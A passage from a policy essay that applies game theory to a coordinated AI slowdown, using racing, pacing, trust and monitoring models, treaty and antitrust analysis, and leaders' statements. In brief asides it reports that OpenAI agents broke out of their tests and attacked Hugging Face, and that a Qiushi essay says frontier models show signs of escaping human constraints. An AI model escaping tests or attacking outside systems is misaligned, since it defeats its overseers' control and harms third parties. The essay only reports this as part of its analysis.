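Suppose both firms are still racing when λ reaches α, and each can immediately see what the other does. If A stops, B has nothing to gain from racing alone, so B stops too. Because A can end the race by stopping, it does. Perfect observation therefore caps how far the technology goes. With more complicated profit functions, the firms may stop earlier and at different times, but the leader always goes at least as far as a monopolist would.

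The ceiling is higher than the firms would like. When both advance together, their profits grow at only α − β, so both would be better off stopping once the hazard λ passes α − β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, that is a hazard of 0.25, but neither firm stops until the hazard reaches 0.5. Between 0.25 and 0.5, each would exploit the other's restraint, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and observation doesn't solve this. Above 0.5, each wants to stop if the other does, as in an assurance game, so being able to watch each other lets them stop together.

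### Slow news and the wish to stop second

Suppose instead that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Until then, the firm that stopped loses customers to its rival, and the danger continues.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with α = 0.5, β = 0.25, a constant hazard of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1. Relative to current profits, each firm gets 10 if both stop, about 1.18 if both race forever, and about 0.74 if it stops while the other races forever. If news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time on average to arrive, neither firm gains by stopping first against a rival that races until it hears the news. Endless racing is then an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. There is also an equilibrium in which both stop, and each firm would earn more than eight times as much in it.

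In this case, only very slow detection sustains endless racing, since a disaster would strike after one unit of time on average. At lower hazards, detection has to be faster to rule out endless racing. In general, the longest average detection delay that rules it out is (λ − α + β)/(rα), where r is the discount rate.

If news travels faster than this, the race always ends, but each firm wants to stop second. With an average delay of a third of a time unit, stopping first gives a payoff of about 7.1, while racing until news of the rival's stop arrives gives about 8.6. This is a war of attrition, a contest in which holding out hurts both sides but the one that gives in first does worse. It resembles chicken spread out over time, except that the winner also stops once it learns that the other has.

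The firms hold out only briefly when detection is fast. The firm that stops second gains only the lead it builds up during the detection delay, while each firm loses about 7.5 per unit of time as long as both keep racing. Halving the delay therefore roughly halves how far the firms can be expected to overshoot the ceiling.

### How trust and transparency interact

So far each firm has known that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. In their model, trust is the probability that the rival is rational. Two rational firms can stop on a date that both expect, or one can stop first and the other follow.

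On an expected date, each firm is tempted to race a little longer and stop only after hearing that its rival has stopped. Stopping is worthwhile if the odds that the rival is rational are at least

(P − S)/(R − T)

This is the condition for required confidence in an assurance game, with T as the payoff from racing until the news arrives. If the average delay is 3.3 units of time, there are three zones of trust:

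- Below 7%, both firms race forever in every equilibrium.
- Between 7% and 26%, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria.
- Above 26%, stopping immediately is still an equilibrium. Endless racing by two rational firms is limited in every equilibrium, and at twice the threshold odds its probability is at most one quarter.

Faster news about what the other side is doing moves the two thresholds in opposite directions. It makes going first less risky, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also reduces what a side loses by waiting for confirmation, so stopping on an expected date requires more trust.

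Table 20. How the speed of detection affects stopping

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop on an expected date | Trust needed to stop first | Result if trust is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 7% | 26% | Both may stop at once, or both may race forever |
| 1 | 12% | 11% | Both race forever |
| 0.33 | 24% | 7% | One can stop first and the other follow |

When trust is 8%, better monitoring first eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop early, then makes early stopping possible again in a different form. This reversal may not be common, and in the example it occurs only if trust is between about 7% and 12%. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the range would be about 34% to 42%, because firms need more trust to stop when the danger is smaller. Still, an only moderately fast inspection scheme could undermine a pause that rested on simultaneous promises.

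### When firms can slow down and speed up again

Amodei wants companies to slow down rather than stop forever, which Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Each firm can choose any speed between zero and one and change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard depends on how far the leader is past the threshold. Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed g.

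Profits depend on α and β as before. To compare racing with pacing, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make endless racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, possibly rising hazard. Two cutoffs determine what can happen:

- (1 − g)(α − β) is the extra growth in profits when both firms race instead of pacing. If the effective hazard is lower, racing is worth more to both than pacing, and no pacing agreement lasts.
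- (1 − g)α is what a firm's own profits gain in growth when it races instead of pacing, whatever its rival does. If the effective hazard is higher, a leader would rather pace for a while even against a rival that always races.

Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9, the discount rate is 3, the leader is exactly at the safety threshold and its rival is slightly behind. Racing immediately is worth 0.3448 to the leader per unit of its initial profit. If it slows down until its rival catches up and both then race, it gets only 0.3396. The short safe period doesn't make up for the lost lead, so the leader races. But if the rival paces after catching up, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370. The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching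 up.

The model can also represent the critics' suspicion about incumbents. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α exceeds β, so both firms' profits rise when both advance. If β were larger, competition would cost the firms more than progress earned them. The lower cutoff would then be negative, and both would prefer a slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe. Their support for pacing would look the same as that of firms that feared a disaster.

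### Where the parallel with the one-shot games breaks

If each firm must choose once and permanently between pacing (restraining) and racing, the three regions correspond to three of the one-shot games. The next table, which is not Fudenberg and Koh's, gives the payoffs for two firms that start level at the safety threshold. It uses the same values of α, β, g and r, and a hazard that is constant above the threshold.

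Table 21. One firm's payoffs from a permanent choice between pacing and racing

| Hazard | T | R | P | S | One-shot game | When firms can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 | Deadlock | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 | Assurance game | Pacing only |

In the prisoner's dilemma at 0.9, each firm would race if the other's choice were fixed. When the firms can watch each other, one that starts racing gets 0.42 only if its rival never reacts. If the rival starts racing at once, the first firm gets 0.34, less than the 0.40 it would get from pacing. This is the threat of retaliation familiar from repeated games, and it needs no outside enforcer here.

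The parallel with an assurance game also fails at a hazard of 1.2. In an assurance game, mutual racing is an equilibrium because restraining alone achieves nothing. In the dynamic model, the hazard depends only on the leader, so a firm that is ahead can remove the danger by itself. It can hold the frontier at the safety threshold until its rival catches up. At this hazard, the temporary safety is worth more to the leader than the lost lead, so a race in which every firm always presses ahead is not an equilibrium.

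Even when pacing is an equilibrium, firms won't pace from every starting point. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, waiting for safety to catch up means giving up too much growth and living with the danger for too long. With the constant hazard of 0.9, two firms level with each other would pause for at most about 0.12 units of time before preferring to race, and racing for the same length of time puts capabilities far enough ahead of safety to reach that limit. In this example, firms that want to pace have to begin almost as soon as capabilities pass the threshold.

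Faster safety research shortens any pause. It also lowers both cutoffs, because racing gains less on a threshold that is itself moving quickly. If g rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.5. A constant hazard of 0.6 would then rule out the racing equilibrium. But when the hazard starts at zero and grows with the distance from safety, some racing equilibria remain however close g comes to the maximum speed.

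Amodei's reason for changing his mind is in effect a claim about g. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about alignment from the weak models of the time. He now calls current models a gold mine of insight and expects that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the speed of safety research depends partly on capabilities, whereas Fudenberg and Koh hold it constant. They also assume both firms can see exactly where the safety threshold is. Real companies would need to agree on a stand-in for it, and the dispute over perplexity shows how hard it is to find one.

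### How late the news can arrive

Companies use their newest models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough months late. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the rival can't see the model, and the model brings neither profit nor danger. A firm that races in secret therefore builds a lead for the whole lag before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead in the race that follows.

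Between the two cutoffs, pacing lasts only if the lag is no longer than the maximum at which a secret race followed by an open one is worth exactly as much as pacing. The values below come from applying their formula to the running values of α, β, g and r, again with a constant hazard above the threshold.

Table 22. The longest lag at which pacing lasts

| Hazard | Longest lag | Secret lead built up by then |
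|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 or more | No limit | – |

Below 0.5, pacing fails even if each company discloses everything immediately. Disclosure therefore matters most when the danger is moderate, and a company that thinks the danger only slightly outweighs the gain from racing needs to learn almost immediately what its rivals are doing. Even then, disclosure only makes pacing possible, because racing together is an equilibrium outcome at every lag in this version of the model. The companies would still have to convince each other that they were going to pace.

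Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, and they suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag. This would work only if rivals learned what the evaluators found. Amodei lists the evaluators' tasks as checking safety commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess alignment. An evaluator who did all of this but kept a model's capabilities confidential would not shorten the lag.

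The model is also a partial answer to Karpf's objection that evaluators need penalties behind them. Between the cutoffs, the penalty for racing is that the rival races too. But if the companies estimate that the hazard is below the lower cutoff, he is right that evaluators alone would change nothing. The companies in the model count only their own lost profits as harm from a disaster, so they may race at a level of danger the public would never accept.

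### Whether a pause ends the danger

More transparency never hurts pacing in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, but it can undo early stopping in the earlier *Racing to Ruin*. In the later model, both firms are known to be rational and are already pacing, so faster news exposes a firm that speeds up. In the earlier model, each firm is still racing and is unsure whether its rival will ever stop, so faster news also rewards a firm for waiting to see what its rival does. Companies that already keep to an agreed pace therefore have more reason to welcome evaluators than companies that are waiting for each other to slow down.

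The ability to restart can both weaken and support restraint. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms could restart, the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* would no longer hold, because a firm that stopped couldn't count on its rival to stay stopped. But the threat to resume racing could support an earlier stop, before the hazard reached α. The pacing equilibrium in the later paper relies on such a threat. A speed limit on training is easy to reverse, while dismantling chips and factories, the stricter option MIRI considered for its treaty, is closer to an irreversible stop.

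The models also differ on what a pause achieves. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends when both firms stop. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, capabilities that are ahead of safety stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up.

If safety never caught up, a higher level of danger could prolong the race. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard persists at its current level after the firms stop. Continuing then costs them only the increase in the hazard, and a firm stops when α is no greater than

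(rate at which the hazard is growing)/(r + λ)

With α = 0.5, r = 0.1 and a hazard growing at rate 0.1, a firm stops if the current hazard is 0.05 but continues if it is 0.2. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, because a firm that already expects to lose its profits has less reason to protect them.

The attack on Hugging Face suggests that persistent danger is the more realistic assumption, because it came from agents that OpenAI had already built. It also casts doubt on the idea that a model is harmless before deployment, since those agents broke out of OpenAI's tests. A pause in training wouldn't have prevented the attack unless OpenAI had also restricted what its existing agents could do.

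## Unequal rivals, many players and rivalries inside countries

Most of the tables so far give both sides the same payoffs. Real rivals differ in what they own, what they fear and how far ahead they are, so their preferences can fit different games. Suppose A expects a shared harm of c = 25 from racing and B expects c = 10, with k = 16 for both. A's preferences are then those of an assurance game and B's are those of a prisoner's dilemma. B races whatever A does, and A's best response is to race too.

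Here the two sides disagree about the danger, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model two states agree about it but face different games because one is ahead.

### How a lead changes the game

The model has four quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W.
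- C is the cost to each side of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against the value of a safe win.
- The uncertainty, σ, determines how loosely a lead translates into victory.

A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. In return, racing against a restrained rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. If σ is 0.1, this multiplies the odds by about 4.5 and turns an even chance of winning into 82%.

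Let L be a state's chance of losing when both choose the same pace. For the leader, L = 1/(1 + e^(Δ/σ)). A state restrains against a restrained rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))L − 1

and restrains against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)L − 1

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the right-hand sides are about 5.2L − 1 and 19.7L − 1. At parity, L is one half, so the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they play an assurance game, called Trust. Above 8.9, each state holds back regardless of what the other does, which is called Safe Harmony.

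A gap gives the two states different thresholds, because the state more likely to lose has more to gain from racing. With a gap of 0.3, the leader has a 95% chance of winning if both choose the same pace.

Table 23. Payoffs with a gap of 0.3 and C = 2

| | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.76 | Harmony |
| Laggard | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.26 | −0.29 | Prisoner's dilemma |

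In the world of Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The laggard's chance of winning rises from 5% to 18%. The chance of catastrophe is 15% of that 18%, or 2.7%, compared with 15% if both raced.

A unilateral pause is therefore in this leader's interest, but the laggard races whether or not the leader does, so even proof that the leader has stopped wouldn't change its choice. The laggard gains only about 0.05 by racing, so a small expected penalty would be enough to stop it, and inspectors would have to watch only the laggard. A less one-sided prize would also work. If losing safely were worth 40% as much as winning (W = 0.6), the laggard would hold back as long as the leader did.

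The pause may not last, because a real laggard would catch up. The model leaves this out by having each state choose only once. At C = 2, pausing against a racing laggard is better for the leader only if the gap is above about 0.17. Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a significant lead is based on the same reasoning.

Export controls on advanced chips are meant to widen the gap between rival states. Roussel and colleagues don't model these controls, but their formulas imply that the effect of a wider gap depends on how bad both states think a catastrophe would be.

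Table 24. What two states do as the gap widens (W = 1, σ = 0.1)

| Gap | Leader's chance of winning at equal pace | If C = 2 | If C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Both restrain or both race | Both restrain or both race |
| 0.1 | 73% | Both race | Both restrain |
| 0.3 | 95% | Leader restrains, laggard races | Both restrain |

At C = 2, a modest lead rules out mutual restraint. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 27% to 62% by racing alone, and the leader's advantage is too small for it to hold back while the laggard races. At C = 5, the same lead results in mutual restraint, because the leader restrains whatever the laggard does, and a laggard that knows this prefers to restrain too. Export controls could therefore start a race between states that fear a catastrophe only moderately, and end one between states that fear it more. They may also make the laggard expect worse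 treatment if it loses, which raises W and makes racing more attractive.

The model makes a moratorium look more attractive than the paper's title suggests, because when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, only safely. The leader's payoff of 0.95 from mutual restraint comes mostly from its chance of winning that safe race. If a real halt, in which nobody builds superintelligence, were worth less than 0.54 to the leader, it would rather race alone. The uncertainty σ works more like luck than like doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, as the paper describes it, because one state always wins. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds at parity to about 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed then adds less to a state's chance of winning.

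### One holdout among many

Roussel and colleagues expect more players to make a pause harder to sustain, and the running example shows why. Suppose ten developers have agreed on a cap, and the full harm c falls on all of them as soon as one races. Each gains 16 in competitive position by racing, at the others' expense. Nine expect c = 25 and would keep the cap if everyone did. The tenth expects c = 10, so it gains 6 by racing alone. Once it races, the harm is done, and each of the other nine gains 16 by racing too. The nine end up with 35 each instead of 60.

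By its own estimate, the tenth developer ends up with 50, also down from 60. If the agreement lapses for everyone as soon as one party breaks it, the tenth has a reason to keep the cap, provided that the others would notice a breach before it won. The threat of a lapse also has to be believable. The laggard in Table 23 would not believe it, because it would know that the leader was going to restrain itself anyway.

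An agreement that needs all ten members also fails if one refuses to sign, as has happened with the test-ban treaty. A lower minimum membership lets the others go ahead without the holdout, but this helps only if a single racer does limited damage. In the example, nine developers that held back while the tenth raced would get about 33 each, less than the 35 they would get by racing. If each racer instead caused everybody a harm of 4, all ten would have prisoner's dilemma preferences, but a partial agreement could still benefit its members.

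Table 25. Ten developers when each racer adds a harm of 4

| Number that restrain | Payoff to each that restrains | Payoff to each that races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 |
| 4 | 25 | 43 |
| 7 | 43 | 60 |
| 9 | 54 | 72 |
| 10 | 60 | – |

An agreement needs at least four members to leave them better off than no agreement. If it requires seven members and has exactly seven, a member that left openly would make the agreement collapse, and its payoff would fall from 43 to 20. But outsiders do better than members, so every developer would like to be one of the three that stay out, and the contest for those places resembles chicken.

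A treaty can make staying out less attractive. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) points out that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted trade with countries outside it. A country then wants to join if it expects enough others to join, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game. In Table 25, this would require exclusion to lower an outsider's payoff by more than 12. MIRI's draft treaty, which reserves large groups of AI chips for members, could change the game in this way if members controlled most of the chip supply.

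### When the disaster has a threshold

Fear of a disaster can also hold an agreement together if everyone knows what would trigger it. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips to the group. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the other ten €1 each, and every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before contributing, the students announced a target for the group and a pledge of their own, but neither was binding.

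If the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine members give 15 chips each, a student who gives nothing saves €6 but loses €15.75, so giving 15 is the best reply. If the threshold is instead equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each additional €1 chip within that range reduces the risk of disaster by one percentage point. Counting the 5-cent payment, the chip is worth 20 cents to the student who buys it and €2 to the whole group, so the students are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

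Table 26. Results for ten groups in each version

| Threshold | Loss if missed | Groups that avoided the loss | Average total | Students who gave less than they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 | 151 | 2% |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 | 156 | 2% |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 | 77 | 82% |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 | 80 | 75% |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when players were unsure of the threshold. The two groups that failed with a known threshold did so because one student in each gave far less than promised, so even in a coordination game one player could make the group fail despite the other nine's contributions.

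Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. In theory, the range of possible thresholds can be no wider than

loss / (cost of an expensive chip − its payment to the buyer) = 15/0.95 = 15.8 chips

With a range of 145 to 155, four of the ten groups removed the risk completely and the other six reduced it. With a range of 140 to 160, all ten failed. Better information therefore helped only once it narrowed the range enough, and narrowing it from 100 chips to 20 didn't keep any group from failing. Even so, an uncertain threshold seems to be better than none, because players cooperate more when they face one, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

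Nobody knows at what level of capability developers would lose control of an AI system, or whether there is a single such level. Suppose one more step in capability is worth 6 to a developer and a disaster would mean a loss of 100. If the danger point is equally likely to be any of the next ten steps, the first step has an expected loss of 10 and the developer stops. If it could be any of the next twenty, the expected loss is 5 and the developer goes on.

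But the size of the loss matters as much as the uncertainty. By the 2014 formula, students who stood to lose €150 instead of €15 could have tolerated a range ten times as wide. Developers who believe that human extinction is at stake might restrain themselves despite great uncertainty, so the experiments don't show that cooperation on AI has to fail. Barrett (2013) likewise found that even a known threshold makes treaties easy only when avoiding the catastrophe is worth far more than it costs.

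AI also differs from the experiment in who can cause the disaster. The students' chips counted toward a group total, so a generous member could make up for a stingy one. Careful AI developers can't compensate for a reckless one if a single dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe.

A legal threshold can't replace a natural one, because a developer who crosses the legal one faces no consequences unless an authority imposes a penalty. Research that showed more precisely where the real danger lies would reduce the need for penalties, but only if developers believed the findings.

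### Companies under one government

Roussel and colleagues treat each country as a single player, although they note that a governing party facing an election may put its short-term interests before the country's. Companies inside a country are also racing each other, but unlike rival states, they answer to a government that can fine them for breaking a cap.

However, the domestic and international races affect each other. A law that slows every American company equally doesn't change their ranking, but it may shrink the country's lead over China. A government that sees the international race as a prisoner's dilemma therefore has a reason to let the domestic one continue. In September 2026, President Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

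Without a law, the companies would have to agree among themselves, and antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from doing that. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Some agreements, including those to limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without hearing any justification.

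Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, and that the commitments, verification and penalties that make a pause effective would also prove that an agreement existed. Pleading safety might not help, because the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition endangered the public in a case about engineers who had banned competitive bidding. Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that triggers a pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The last column of the table adds the game in which each version might be enough.

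Table 27. Three ways for companies to pause

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead | Game in which it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Harmony, or an assurance game between companies that already trust each other |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses | Easier to defend, but still similar to a joint restraint | Assurance game |
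| The companies make a formal agreement to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se | Prisoner's dilemma, if it includes penalties |

American law therefore most readily allows the arrangements that depend most on trust. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of private agreement they need is also the kind most likely to be illegal.

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of all paying subscribers. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this reduces the value of their subscriptions, Fortune reported. The agreement was allegedly made largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly welcomed it. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements,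 according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

The court would have to decide whether such statements amount to an agreement. In an assurance game, a natural way for a company to reassure its rivals is to say publicly that it would slow down if they did. If the plaintiffs win, companies will have good reason to stop making such statements. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lawyer says that private agreements between profit-seeking companies are the wrong way to control a technology that "could kill us all".

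Amodei had foreseen the problem, and his essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. A waiver for conversations might be enough if the companies only need to reassure each other or choose a common test. It wouldn't cover a binding limit with penalties, which seems necessary if the companies face the race to the bottom Amodei describes. The companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

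That headline gives the administration's view. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson had already questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Congress has shown some interest. Earlier in the year, senators tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

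Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption too. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel how the law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities. Most thought existing law could deal with it but wanted guidance from the agencies, such as a Justice Department letter reviewing a specific plan. One said that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that limit competition. Another thought the developers' conduct had already shown the need for regulation in advance. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also sees more room for joint safety work under existing law than the argument over a waiver suggests.

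Guidance would mainly reassure companies about the federal agencies. Felstead points out that companies would still face class actions, triple damages and state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy. The September lawsuit is one such class action. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, though unlikely in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, those that stopped would be obeying the law instead of conspiring, and the statute could include the penalties that a private agreement lacks.

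## Evidence about which game the players are in

A joint pause needs statutory penalties if companies would break it even if they were sure the others would keep it. In the running example, a developer that expects a shared harm of c = 10 would break the pause, and one that expects c = 25 would keep it. Both developers race as long as their rivals do, and both prefer a joint pause to an open race. They behave differently only when a rival restrains itself, and AI developers have rarely faced such a rival.

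Table 28. What a party's choices would reveal about its payoffs

| What an observer sees | What it shows | Games it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The party races while its rival races | P > S | Chicken, harmony |
| It accepts a binding limit on both sides | R > P | Deadlock |
| It restrains while its rival races | S > P | Prisoner's dilemma, assurance game, deadlock |
| It races although it is sure its rival is restraining | T > R | Assurance game, harmony |
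| It restrains although it could race unseen against a restrained rival | R > T | Prisoner's dilemma, chicken, deadlock |

If a party holds back when its rival does, that is evidence about which game they are in only if the party could have raced undetected, because a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may also hold back for fear of retaliation.

### What leaders say

Fudenberg and Koh quote remarks by Hassabis and Amodei as one exchange, but the remarks came from separate sessions at Davos in January 2026, according to the original report, Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. On a panel with Amodei, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good, and Amodei replied, "I would prefer that." Hassabis gave his answer about a pause in a different session, so Amodei endorsed a slower pace rather than a pause.

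Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) gives a fuller version of his reply. After "I think so", he described his old hope that the best researchers would take the final steps to AGI together, in an international body like the physics laboratory CERN. He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees".

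Chang asked Hassabis what he would advocate, rather than what he would do, if he were sure of the others' restraint. A player of the prisoner's dilemma could honestly give the answer Hassabis gave while intending to break the pause. A more revealing question would be whether DeepMind would stop if its rivals had stopped and could not find out what DeepMind was doing.

The answer may also be cheap talk. Robert Wright, a journalist quoted in New Savanna, called it "actually a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expects all the other companies to agree soon. Suppose the chance of a universal pause is 1%. A prisoner's dilemma player who promised to join and kept the promise would give up an expected 0.06 (1% of the 6 it could gain by cheating in the running example), which is less than a little public goodwill would be worth.

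Such an answer is only weak evidence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an observer thinks the two games equally likely and expects 95% of assurance players and 80% of prisoner's dilemma players to say yes. A yes then raises the probability of an assurance game from 50% to 54%, which is below the 64% confidence that a careful rival needs at c = 25.

Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same remarks. Transformer described the executives as "trapped in a prisoner's dilemma", because each would prefer to slow down but none will do so alone. That reason fits an assurance game equally well. Fudenberg and Koh took the remarks to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, which makes the problem one of coordination.

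Amodei's other comments on the panel are more informative, because he distinguished between two rivalries. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, the moderator suggested that he could just slow down. Amodei answered that he couldn't while geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He added that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

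He seems to think that he and Hassabis are in an assurance game, or at least in a game that two people who know each other can manage. His view of China is harder to classify. He might believe that its government would exploit American restraint, or only that nobody could check whether China was showing restraint too. He also left out the other American companies, and by September he wanted governments to compel them to accept evaluators.

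Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a more concrete proposal that Hassabis made in July. Companies would at first volunteer their models for safety tests up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, every frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, whatever country it came from. A company that supports compulsory tests for everyone, including itself, probably prefers mutual restraint to an open race, which is evidence against deadlock. However, it may also expect to pass more easily than its competitors.

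In June, Anthropic said that developers would have an enormous incentive to defect quietly from a slowdown. This remark deserves more weight than a general wish to slow down, because a company that hoped to exploit its rivals' trust would have reason to play down that incentive. But Anthropic was describing developers in general and arguing for verification, so the remark is weaker evidence about what Anthropic itself would do.

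An essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November 2026 that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. If China's leadership shares this view, it expects a larger c than many American supporters of racing assume. That would make an assurance game more likely, but the leadership could fear losing control of AI and still care more about being first.

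### When a government doesn't want the deal it is negotiating

Disarmament talks in the 1950s show how far a government's public position can be from its preferences. By May 1955, the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty. But in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) used declassified American documents to show that the US government did not favour an agreement at the time. He concluded that the game had been deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma.

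The documents took decades to become public. One was a memorandum that the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, sent to President Eisenhower in June 1955. Officials withheld much of it in 1982, and Evangelista obtained the full text only in July 1989. If evidence about AI negotiations becomes public as slowly, it will come too late to help anyone designing an agreement now.

Evangelista also objected to treating a government as one player with one set of preferences. He thought the American position depended on domestic coalitions, including groups that pressed for more arms. An offer to slow down AI may likewise come from officials who want an agreement that others in their government would block.

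### Investment and broken promises

Supporters of racing often point to Chinese spending. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a plan by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. The institute argues that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. But Alibaba made its plan while American companies were racing, when a careful company would invest too. The investment would be much stronger evidence of a prisoner's dilemma if it had continued after a credible American halt.

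For the same reason, racing after calling for a pause doesn't prove bad faith. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk signed it and launched his own AI company, xAI, later that year. He may never have meant to hold back, but launching xAI would also fit an assurance game, because nobody else paused and a player in that game races when the others do.

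Weakened promises are also consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. Anthropic said it was giving up its unconditional promise to pause because competitors were pressing ahead, so it was responding to racing rather than restraint. If a developer broke a promise while its rivals were visibly keeping theirs, that would be much stronger evidence about which game the players are in.

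The best evidence would be a rival's response to real restraint that is visible, seems likely to last, and comes early enough for the rival to change its plans. OpenAI's two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning and Anthropic's six-week delay, both in 2026, were too short to be good tests. A competitor that kept training meanwhile may have been exploiting the pause, or it may have expected the pause to end before its own next decision.

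### How dangerous people think AI is

Surveys mainly help estimate c, the shared harm. The 15% risk of catastrophe in Roussel and colleagues' model is based partly on data from more than 2,700 researchers. Between 38% and 51.4% of them saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Median forecasts of extinction alone are often around 5%.

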